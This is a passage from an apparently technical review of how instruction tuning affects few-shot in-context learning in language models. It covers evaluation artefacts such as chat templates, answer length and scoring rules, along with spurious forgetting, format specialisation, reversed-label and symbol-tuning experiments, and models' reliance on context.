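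A template can also lower scores. In July 2024, the developer pankajmathur complained in *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues* that the leaderboard had given the model orca_mini_v6_8b a score of 1.38 out of 100 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The developer's own run, with five demonstrations and no template, gave 35.64% correct. The leaderboard sets random guessing, which is 10% here, to zero, so 35.64% becomes about 28.5 on its scale. That is still the difference between a competent model and one that is hardly better than guessing. The two runs may also have used different software, so the template may not be the whole cause.

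One can also argue that plain text is the fairer choice. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a method for inferring which models are related from their responses to prompts. Leaving out the chat template improved the method's predictions by 1–3%, and the paper concludes that plain text allows a more direct comparison between chat and base models. This makes sense for tracing ancestry, where the aim is to find what the models have in common. It is less convincing for testing whether a model can still do something, because such a test should give the model a good chance to succeed.

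### How a right answer can score 0.46

A prompt can be fair while the scoring is not. Suppose a question asks which age group was the second largest, the reference answer is "25 to 44", and the tuned model replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44". Under the rules for SQuAD, the scoring program ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles and then counts shared words. The reply has twelve words, or ten without its two articles. Three of them are in the reference answer, so precision is 3/10, and all three words of the reference appear in the reply, so recall is 1:

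$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.3\times 1}{0.3+1}\approx 0.46$$

(Counting the articles would give 0.40.) The reply is correct but loses more than half of the credit, and it would get none under exact match. The wrong answer "25 to 34" would get a higher F1 than this correct sentence, 0.67, because two of its three words match.

If demonstrations with short answers get the tuned model to write only "25 to 44", its score more than doubles, although its understanding of the passage hasn't changed. When the model still writes longer answers, the base model gets a lead that also comes from answer length rather than better understanding.

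Testers of chat models have repeatedly found that long replies fail exact-match scoring. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) describes an experiment on grade-school maths problems that was meant to use no examples. The chat models kept replying in several sentences and failing exact match, so the researchers added examples to shorten the replies. Four was the smallest number that reliably produced the right format.

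Stopping rules cause similar errors. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the leaderboard's earlier version of GSM8K ended a model's answer at a colon, so a reply that opened with "Let's work through this step by step:" would have ended there. Some models scored zero on GSM8K for this reason but got decent scores on harder competition maths. It also reports that chat models sometimes did considerably worse than their base models on the competition problems, apparently because they had become "exceedingly verbose".

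*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested models on maths problems while making them skip or repeat some of their layers, with answers limited to 50 tokens. For Qwen3-32B, one fixed rearrangement of the layers raised accuracy on the second-hardest set from 16.6% to 33.5%. Accuracy rose because the model started to give its answer before the cut-off, not because it reasoned better.

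Counting the replies that the scoring program can't read is a useful precaution. The developers of lm-evaluation-harness recommend checking for mismatched answer filters when a score looks odd. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that 0% of replies were unreadable both before and after the training it studies, which rules out unreadable answers as a cause of the changes in score. Reporting this rate for a base model and its tuned version would remove one of the main doubts about a few-shot comparison between them.

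### Trying several formats and ranking the answers

One way to test each model fairly is to try several prompt formats and keep its best score. If the tuned model matches its base model in any format, given the same demonstrations, it can still do the task from them. Failure in every format tested is much weaker evidence that the ability is lost, because another format might have worked.

Both models have to be tested on the same set of formats, with the best format chosen separately for each. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares prompt templates that differ in wording, not in chat markers, using one at a time. The best template was the same across models on only about 30% of the datasets, so a format chosen because it suited the base model is a poor guess for the tuned one. The best of several scores is also too high on average. If five formats are equally good and their scores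 differ only by independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points above the true value on average. Choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting the score on another avoids this bias.

Li and Ni treat each number of demonstrations as a separate condition and call one model better only if it leads in every condition. In their tests, averaging the zero-shot and two-shot results would have produced a single winner in 15 of the 16 cases where the ranking reversed. One could apply the same rule to the three forms of prompt. A tuned model that trails its base in plain text but leads in alternating turns hasn't become better or worse at few-shot tasks in general, and the average of the two results wouldn't describe its performance with either form of prompt.

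Likelihood scoring avoids the problem of long replies because the model ranks given answers instead of writing its own. If tuning lowers a model's score on written answers but not on ranked ones, the likely cause is the form of its replies. But the test only works on tasks with a fixed list of candidate answers, and it requires access to the model's probabilities. Lm-evaluation-harness can't run it through the chat interfaces that many commercial models offer.

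Likelihood scores also depend on the prompt. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 base and tuned models on nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions, apparently without demonstrations. They first asked each model for the correct option. In a separate condition, they turned each option into a statement, with no question or list of choices, and checked whether the model assigned the true statement the highest probability. Instruction tuning improved the answers to direct questions but had only a limited effect on the ranking of statements. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that tuning leaves a model's preferences between answers largely unchanged and mainly changes how the model acts on them.

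In a smaller test of 51 models, the usual likelihood scoring, which keeps the question and options in the prompt, gave results similar to direct questions. It therefore doesn't isolate a model's knowledge from the effects of the prompt format. If a model processes a list of demonstrations incorrectly, it could rank the candidate answers badly for the same reason it would generate a bad answer. Ranking bare statements removes more of the format, but it also removes the demonstrations, so it can't measure few-shot use.

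Some losses persist under likelihood scoring. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, Hugging Face gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 4.92 points and its base model 19.67, on a scale where guessing scores zero (about 28.7% and 39.8% correct). Long replies can't explain the gap, because the leaderboard ranked the options by likelihood. Hugging Face wonders whether Meta's extensive tuning damaged the model's expert knowledge. But the leaderboard used no demonstrations for GPQA, so the result doesn't show how the model uses them, and a chat template may also have affected how it ranked the options.

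### Recovery by changing only the prompt

If rewording a prompt restores a lost score without any change to the weights, the model must have kept what it needed for the task. Kotha and colleagues rely on this reasoning in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). They argue that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt is asking for, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the tuning data. They report that changing the prompt can recover in-context learning. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite the paper for the broader point that a different prompt can restore capabilities that seemed lost.

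The idea that the prompt format hides the ability is close to the Bayesian account, in which tuning changes the model's prior over tasks. A prompt that looks less like the tuning data might avoid triggering the changed prior, and the model can still carry out the task once it has identified which task is intended.

This test is weaker if the new prompt contains more information than the old one. Suppose a tuned model ignores three labelled tweets but does well when the tester adds "Reply with only Positive or Negative". Its knowledge of sentiment is clearly intact, but it may be following the instruction rather than the examples, so the recovery doesn't show that it can still learn from examples. A cleaner test would change only the markers and layout, or use arbitrary labels that no instruction mentions. As with the search for the best format, a failure to recover the score may only mean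 that nobody has found the right prompt.

### Recovery after more training

Another test is to train the model a little more and see how quickly the lost performance comes back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tried this with invented people to control what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

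To check whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues trained it on half of the old questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. The halves didn't overlap, so this training couldn't have taught the model the tested facts. Accuracy on the held-out half was almost 100% when they started from the model after its first 150 steps of training on the new people, and still 96% when they started from the end of that training. The model had kept nearly all the facts but had lost the ability to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

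Half of the questions about 100,000 people is a lot of training data, but their other experiment used much less. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it accept any request, which lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) states that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse spurious forgetting, whereas a true loss requires extensive retraining on the full data.

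Quick recovery with further training is better evidence that a model kept its facts than that it kept a skill. A model can't learn one person's birthday from another's, so if it recovers facts that were left out of the training, it probably still had them. But MetaICL showed that practice with some demonstrations can teach a model to use others, so training on demonstrations might rebuild the skill instead of uncovering it. Quick recovery suggests that the skill was hidden only if the same amount of training helps much less in a similar model that never had it.

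Palit and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because in their experiment recall of the old facts returns while the model trains only on new ones. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it on new biographies whose answers came from the same part of the vocabulary as B's. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered before declining slowly and permanently.

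They explain this with a small model of memory in which each fact has a key (what the fact is about) and a value (the answer). The keys share a common part:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is the same for all facts, *e<sub>i</sub>* is specific to fact *i*, and α sets how much they share. The model turns each key into a hidden state *h<sub>i</sub>* and reads the answer from it. Because the keys overlap, each training step on new facts also moves the hidden states of old ones. To a good approximation, every old fact *a* moves at the same rate and in the same direction:

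$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

Here δ̄<sub>B</sub> is the average gradient of the loss over the new facts. If all the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary, this average pushes all hidden states towards that half, and the model stops giving answers from the other half. But adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the old facts remain distinguishable. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift interferes with the new answers too. In a network with a normalisation layer, which keeps the size of the hidden states fixed, further training then removes the shift.

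At the worst point of the collapse, the correct answer for most of the old facts in set A still ranked first among the answers from its own half of the vocabulary. Likelihood scoring would therefore have found most of this knowledge if the candidates came only from that half, but missed it if they included the new answers.

In the slow decline at the end, by contrast, small changes specific to each fact accumulate, and undoing the common shift helps less and less. Both processes can occur in one model, and a single accuracy score can't separate them. Palit and colleagues also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing one direction from each weight update, with no further training. Their result concerns stored facts, so it needs testing before it is applied to in-context learning. But some kinds of tuning meet the condition for a common shift quite well, because all their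 answers have the same form.

### Format specialisation

The most direct study of this for few-shot use is *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022). Wang, Si and colleagues tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task where every answer was "True" or "False". They then gave the model other tasks with demonstrations in the prompt. After 300 training steps, it replied "True" or "False" to 90% of TriviaQA questions, even though the prompt contained an example with a proper answer. After 500 steps, it did so for more than 99% of the sentences it was supposed to translate into German.

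Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, where format includes the length, style and language of the output. To find out when it happens, they compared the gradient on the real RTE data with the gradient on the same data with randomly shuffled labels. Training on shuffled labels can't teach the model which statements follow from a passage, only that the answer is one of two words. At the start of tuning, the two gradients pointed in almost exactly the same direction (a cosine similarity close to 1), but by step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. So the model learned the form of the answers before most of the content.

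This suggested a remedy in two stages, called ProMoT. Wang and colleagues first freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt is too small to learn the whole task, but it can absorb the format. They then freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it in place, so the model's own weights have less need to learn the format. For a task with a different format, they remove the soft prompt. The table gives scores with four demonstrations, before tuning and after each kind of tuning on RTE:

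| Task | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (inference, accuracy) | 51.79 | 82.14 | 67.86 |
| WiC (word meaning, accuracy) | 49.69 | 50.16 | 53.61 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 19.02 | 0.11 | 18.66 |
| WebQuestions (exact match) | 13.04 | 0.05 | 13.19 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 8.83 | 0.00 | 3.69 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| XSum (summaries, Rouge-2) | 2.35 | 0.00 | 7.01 |
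| WikiLingua (summaries, Rouge-2) | 1.33 | 0.00 | 4.90 |

Ordinary tuning reduced six of the eight scores to almost zero. The exceptions, CB and WiC, are tasks whose answers have the same form as RTE's. ProMoT kept the question-answering scores about the same and improved the summaries, but both translation scores fell by more than half. Accuracy on RTE itself was slightly higher with ProMoT (92.78%) than with ordinary tuning (92.06%).

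The four-shot score for English-to-German translation fell from 8.83 to 0.18 after ordinary tuning on English-to-French translation, but rose to 15.55 after tuning with ProMoT. Both models trained on the same French data, so what they learned about translation should have helped with German. Most likely the ordinary model had also learned to always write in French.

TriviaQA accuracy still fell to 0.03% when every RTE prompt in ordinary tuning included a demonstration. This fits the theory and evidence for spreading demonstrations over many tasks, because tuning on one task with one answer format teaches the model to expect that format every time. Tuning on just two tasks together, RTE and French translation, left one-shot TriviaQA accuracy at 15.76%, not far below the original 17.58%.

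ProMoT prevents the damage rather than reversing it, so it doesn't settle whether the ability was lost or hidden. Its success shows that a model can learn RTE and keep its few-shot scores, but not that the ordinarily tuned model, which answers "True" to everything, could still answer the questions. Ranking real candidate answers by likelihood, or briefly retraining the model, would have tested that. Tuning on a single task with two possible answers is also an extreme case. Chat models train on thousands of kinds of request, and their tendency to write in full sentences is a much milder restriction than being limited to two words.

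### The plain-text studies again

OpenAI's results for InstructGPT include a rough version of the likelihood test. The 175B PPO model's largest drops in few-shot performance were all on tasks with written answers. This suggests that the form of the replies caused the drops, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

Verbosity alone could explain the PPO model's few-shot score on SQuADv2, which was 17.8 points below GPT-3's. On a scale of 0 to 1, a correct answer's F1 score falls by about 0.54 if the answer comes in a sentence like the one about age groups. If the PPO model had put a third of its answers into such sentences, it would have lost about 17.8 points without getting any more questions wrong. OpenAI's cut at the first line break would not have removed these sentences. This is only a calculation of what is possible, and confirming it would require checking the model's actual replies.

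Verbosity is a less likely explanation for the drop in translation scores. Adding five words to a correct 25-word translation lowers BLEU by about 18%, but the PPO model scored a third lower than GPT-3. The rest of the drop could come from freer wording, which BLEU also penalises, or from worse translation.

A missing chat template probably explains little about InstructGPT, because its tuning prompts were mostly ordinary text from labelers and customers, and some contained demonstrations. It is a greater concern for recent chat models. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that forgetting or verbosity may explain weaker few-shot performance, but their results on written answers, which come from plain-text prompts, don't show which is responsible. Repeating those tasks with the demonstrations as alternating chat turns would help. If Llama-2 70B's 3.9-point loss disappeared, the format would be the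 problem, and if it remained, the case for a lost ability would be stronger.

A model's errors can also show why it failed. The translation model that Alves and colleagues tuned without demonstrations sometimes copied part of the prompt when they gave it examples. It had only seen requests with a single text to translate, so it may have taken the examples for part of that text. If so, it misread the prompt's layout. This explanation is consistent with the much lower rate of such errors after training with demonstrations.

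The success of the pretraining mix is consistent with both accounts. Pretraining text may protect an ability that tuning would otherwise damage, but it also keeps the model used to continuing plain text. Either effect would raise few-shot scores on plain-text prompts. Averaging a tuned model with its base is ambiguous in the same way, because the base model's weights carry both its abilities and its familiarity with plain-text prompts. Separating the two effects would require testing models tuned with and without the mix in a format that suits both. If the mix still helped when the tuned model's replies were short and the demonstrations were in a familiar layout, it would be protecting more than familiarity with the format.

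## Examples that contradict or only partly define the task

In an ordinary few-shot prompt for sentiment classification, the demonstrations label happy tweets "Positive" and unhappy ones "Negative". Because these labels have their usual meanings, a model can answer correctly just by recognizing the task, so a good score doesn't show that it learned anything from how the tweets and labels were paired. Reversed or meaningless labels test that learning more directly. In the main comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned models did worse than the base models with reversed labels but better with meaningless ones.

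### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways of using demonstrations. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned about it in pretraining. Task learning means picking up a mapping from inputs to labels that the model didn't already have. A model that only recognises tasks uses the inputs and the labels but not the pairing between them:

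$$p\big(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change its answers.

Pan and colleagues tested both abilities on 16 classification datasets, using base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. In one condition they drew each demonstration's label at random from the task's usual labels, so only recognition could help. In another they replaced the labels with numbers and removed every hint of the task from the prompt, so the model had to learn the mapping. Because models associate "0" with negative sentiment, the researchers reassigned the numbers at random for each test question.

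With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy changed little with model size or prompt length. GPT-3 with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With numbers as labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones kept improving. The 175B GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with numbers as with the correct words when given 16 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues concede that the large models' success with numbers could still be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to some concept from pretraining.

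An ordinary few-shot score combines recognition and learning, so it could stay the same after tuning even if one improved and the other got worse. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### Reversed labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a harder test in which researchers at Google reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", but scored the answers against the normal labels. A model that follows the demonstrations perfectly would score close to 0%, one that ignores them would keep its usual score, and guessing would give 50%. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the results over six datasets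 with 100 test questions each.

When every label in the examples was reversed, PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters, gave the reversed label up to 69% of the time. Its accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%. None of the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, fell below chance, so instruction tuning had made the models less able to go against a label's usual meaning. Going against that meaning is one case of in-context steerability, the ability to override prior expectations and match new behaviour specified in the prompt.

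The same models give the opposite result with "foo" and "bar" as labels. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, and the difference was largest for the smallest model, where Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and almost caught up with PaLM-62B. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both the use of prior meaning and the ability to learn new mappings, but the use of prior meaning more. This is hard to reconcile with a general loss of in-context learning, because a model that had lost it should also do worse with "foo" and "bar".

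Flan-PaLM's tuning data already included few-shot prompts. Such prompts preserved few-shot scores in tests by Longpre and colleagues, but they did not preserve the ability to follow reversed labels. This is probably because their labels had the usual meanings, so the model could often answer without learning from the examples in the prompt.

A tuned model can still follow reversed labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model, dropped from 90.3% with normal demonstrations to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly followed them. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about 50%. However, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from a later base model, so the difference doesn't show what tuning did. The Google researchers left OpenAI's models out of their comparison of base and tuned models for this reason.

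### Symbol tuning

Tuning on meaningless labels might teach a model to rely on the demonstrations, if tuning on meaningful ones teaches it to rely on what the labels mean. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried this with Flan-PaLM in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They removed the instructions from 22 classification datasets and replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of characters from a set of about 30,000, so the model could find out what a label meant only by comparing the demonstrations. Each training prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class.

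The table gives average accuracy on 11 other tasks before and after symbol tuning, with four demonstrations per class. The test symbols were new to the models. Guessing gives 42.4% accuracy.

| Model | Normal labels, with instructions | Normal labels, no instructions | Symbols, with instructions | Symbols, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
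| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

(Flan-cont-PaLM-62B had more pretraining than Flan-PaLM-62B.)

Scores with symbols rose by 5.5 to 15.8 points. The three larger models also improved slightly with normal labels, but the 8B model lost 6 to 7 points. Wei and colleagues think it may have overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. Although symbol tuning used only text classification, all four models also got better at working out rules for lists of numbers, such as removing the last element, with gains ranging from 18.2 points for the 8B model to 3.6 for the 540B model.

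Wei and colleagues then reversed the labels in both the demonstrations and the test questions, so a model could score well only by following the demonstrations. Flan-PaLM scored far below random guessing. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points at 8B, 33.7 at 62B and 34.0 at 540B, although the training included no reversed labels. The symbol-tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM models or better.

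Symbol tuning removed a strong bias against reversed labels, but it did not make the models reliable at following them. On average they did not score significantly better than guessing, and only some of the datasets had clearly higher scores. Wei and colleagues describe this as restoring an ability that instruction tuning had removed. PaLM itself must therefore have been at about the level of guessing or below in this test, which used a quarter as many demonstrations as the earlier one.

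Another option is to train on the reversed task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tests this on questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Demonstrations alone worked very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially with demonstrations in the training prompts. Such training helps someone who knows in advance which labels they will reverse, but the result doesn't show that the model could reverse others.

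### A strong prior or weak evidence

A tuned model could resist reversed labels because it starts out more certain of the normal ones, or because each demonstration changes its prediction less. Bayes' rule separates these two explanations. If the only possibilities are the normal and the reversed mapping, then after *n* independent demonstrations with reversed labels

$$\log\frac{P(\text{reversed}\mid n)}{P(\text{normal}\mid n)}=\log\frac{P(\text{reversed})}{P(\text{normal})}+n\log\Lambda$$

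where Λ, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable each demonstration is under the reversed mapping than under the normal one.

Suppose Λ is 4. A model that starts with odds of 1:9 for the reversed mapping has odds of 4:9 after one demonstration and 16:9 after two, so it switches at the second. A model that starts at 1:999 reaches only 256:999 after four demonstrations and switches at the fifth, with 1,024:999. The table gives the probability of the reversed mapping for these two invented models and for another that starts at 1:9 but has a Λ of only 1.6:

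| Demonstrations | 1:9, Λ = 4 | 1:999, Λ = 4 | 1:9, Λ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 3 | 88% | 6% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 51% | 54% |
| 8 | >99% | 98% | 83% |

With five demonstrations, the model with the stronger prior and the one that makes weaker use of each demonstration would perform almost the same. Testing with two and with eight would separate them, because the stronger prior shifts the whole curve about 3.4 demonstrations to the right without changing its shape. The lower Λ flattens the curve, so a given change in the odds takes about three times as many demonstrations.

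The formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* makes the same separation. In it, the odds of the right task after *n* demonstrations are

$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

where ρ<sup>+</sup> and ρ<sup>−</sup> are the prior probabilities of the right task and the alternative, and *P*<sup>+</sup> and *P*<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities that each gives to a demonstration. *K* measures how efficiently the model uses each one. In small models trained on artificial text, the fitted *K* rose with the length of the demonstrations, as it should if longer ones carry more information. This formula is the basis for the paper's conclusion that tuning mainly changed the prior of Llama 3.1 8B.

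A stronger prior alone probably doesn't explain Flan-PaLM's results. At a Λ of 4, the 32 reversed demonstrations would multiply the odds by 4<sup>32</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and it's hard to believe any model starts out that certain. Each demonstration must have multiplied the odds by much less than 4. The same must be true for PaLM, since it still gave the normal label 31% of the time. The Google researchers varied the share of reversed labels in the prompt, which also varies the evidence, because a normal demonstration cancels a reversed one in the two-mapping model. But a prompt with both kinds could also mean that the labels are unreliable, so a test that varies the number of consistently reversed demonstrations would be easier to interpret.

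Recent results on small models disagree about reversed labels, and the number of demonstrations may be one reason. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) found that eight correct demonstrations raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 69.5% to 79.3%, while reversed ones lowered it. But its prompts had at most eight demonstrations. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned reversed labels as the number of demonstrations grew, including two with just over a billion parameters.

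*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also suggests that some tests stop adding demonstrations too early. The language model needed many more demonstrations to reverse sentiment labels on financial news than to adopt a persona. The paper uses a model of changing beliefs to predict how the language model responds to demonstrations and to direct changes in its internal activations. On the reversed-label task, the predictions correlated at 0.96 with the language model's behaviour on held-out data.

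More training on a rule also doesn't necessarily give a model a stronger prior for it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that models held to a rule less firmly against contrary evidence when they had more exposure to that rule in training.

### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Demonstrations can also be correct but fit more than one task. Suppose a prompt labels "The duck is in the canyon" X and "The student is in the museum" Y. X could mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor place. Adding a labeled example such as "The hiker is in the meadow" would show which rule is intended, because the two rules give it different labels.

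*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark of sentences that vary in two features. Either feature could determine the label, and the prompts don't state which one does. The benchmark has six features in three pairs. Models and people predicted up to 20 labels in a row and saw the correct answer after each. Since the two features vary independently, the chance that *n* examples still fit both possible rules is 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, or about 6% after five. The labels, X and Y, have no useful prior meaning, so success depends on learning from the labeled examples.

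OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both large tuned models, did best and outperformed the human participants, though an ideal Bayesian learner would have done considerably better. The base 175B GPT-3 did worse than both tuned models and the 6.7B base model, curie. At curie's scale, however, the tuned version did worse than the base model.

The best models at inferring a rule from examples were tuned, which is evidence against a general loss of in-context learning. But tuning may not have caused their advantage. Tamkin and colleagues note that the base and tuned models may also differ in size and training data, and text-davinci-002 does come from a different base model than the original GPT-3.

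A fine-tuning experiment by Tamkin and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They trained the 175B GPT-3 on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. Each prompt had 4 to 20 examples that varied both features. The tuned model matched text-davinci-002 overall and seemed to beat it over the first eight examples. Training on similar prompts that varied only one feature brought no improvement. The model therefore needed practice in choosing between rules, not just practice with demonstrations. InstructGPT's tuning data included few-shot prompts, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that some ambiguous ones may have helped OpenAI's later models.

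The same ambiguity can affect ordinary work. In one test, text-davinci-002 wrote commands to create online storage for named people. Both demonstrations had Japanese names and placed the storage in Japan. For typical white American names, the model often chose another region, but it did this much less often for Indian and Greek names. After one more demonstration with a name from one of these groups, it handled other names from that group almost perfectly. Neither always using Japan nor matching the region to the name was wrong, since the user hadn't said whether the name should matter.

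Not every tuned model chooses well between rules, as the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models in Li and colleagues' tests showed.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

A demonstration is evidence about a rule that the model has to apply to a new input. A passage in the prompt may contain the answer itself, so the model only has to find it and decide whether to use it over what it learned in training. Rejecting a false passage can be the right decision, whereas a user who reverses every label in a prompt almost certainly wants the model to reverse them too. In both cases the prompt conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, but a change in how the model handles one conflict doesn't establish a change in how it handles the other.

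Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked this reliance on the prompt during instruction tuning. They tuned Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common datasets and regularly tested them on false biographies, invented world events and requests to end famous sayings differently. For example, they asked the models to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy".

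Reliance on the prompt rose early in tuning and then fell. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the fall, because standard benchmark scores kept improving during it and, on the famous sayings, reliance peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Explicitly telling the models to prefer the given text didn't prevent the fall.

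At 35%, Llama-2 7B had lost most of an early improvement but still relied on the prompt slightly more than before tuning. The figure from before tuning may also be too low, because Goyal and colleagues put each question into the format of the tuning data, which was new to the base model.

Goyal and colleagues trace the fall in the model's reliance on the prompt to training examples that include a passage but don't require it. For example, a model can answer from memory which country Lionel Messi plays for, even if the prompt contains an overview of his career, but it has to read a table of invented scores to answer questions about them. Early in training, examples that require the passage have larger errors, so they dominate the weight updates and push the model's attention towards the passage. Once the model answers those well, the remaining error comes mostly from questions it could answer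 from memory, and the updates push its attention back towards the subject of the question. Goyal and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified one-layer model.

Their filtering experiments support the explanation. When they kept only the training examples with a passage, about 30% of one dataset, the model's reliance on the passage still fell. When they instead removed the quarter of examples that the model could answer most easily without a passage, reliance hardly fell. Symbol tuning similarly removes the labels that would let a model answer without learning from the demonstrations.

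Adding training examples with false passages was less successful. In one experiment, adding a number of these examples equal to 10% of the original data improved results on the false biographies, which they resembled, but not on the famous sayings. Accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

### Newer models and longer passages

A 2026 comparison of newer models found a much larger difference between base and tuned versions, but only for short statements. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave models a false fact either as a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a longer passage that also described his career in the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the false fact, in per cent:

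| Model | One sentence, base → tuned | Longer passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

When the prompt contained a single sentence, tuning lowered reliance on the prompt by 41 to 50 points. With the longer passage, the drop was 12 points for Qwen and less than 3 for the other models. A stronger prior would produce this pattern if one sentence were no longer enough to overcome it but the longer passage still were. However, the longer passage also repeats the false claim, which may have made the claim easier to copy.

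Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads, small components of the network, that determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads most important for using the prompt sharply reduced the base models' reliance on it. Suppressing the same heads had a smaller effect in the tuned models, which already relied on the prompt less. They conclude that tuning changes how much existing components contribute and does not replace them. Their test covers only facts with one-token answers, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for learning a mapping from demonstrations.

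The chat template can also contribute to the loss. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models became worse at using information from the user's text when the prompt used the chat template. The paper's 2024 version reports that few examples in three common tuning datasets depend on the user's text, which may teach a model to give that text less weight. Marking those examples during training improved results on tasks that depend on the user's text.

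Other kinds of tuning data have the opposite effect. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with accompanying text relied more on the text in the prompt and less on what they had memorised. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3 models in health, economics, law and psychology, more context during fine-tuning improved accuracy when the test prompt contained supporting text, but generally lowered it when the text was missing or contradicted the correct answer. Training a model to follow deliberately reversed labels could similarly make it more likely to follow a document that is wrong.

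## When a tuned model no longer needs examples

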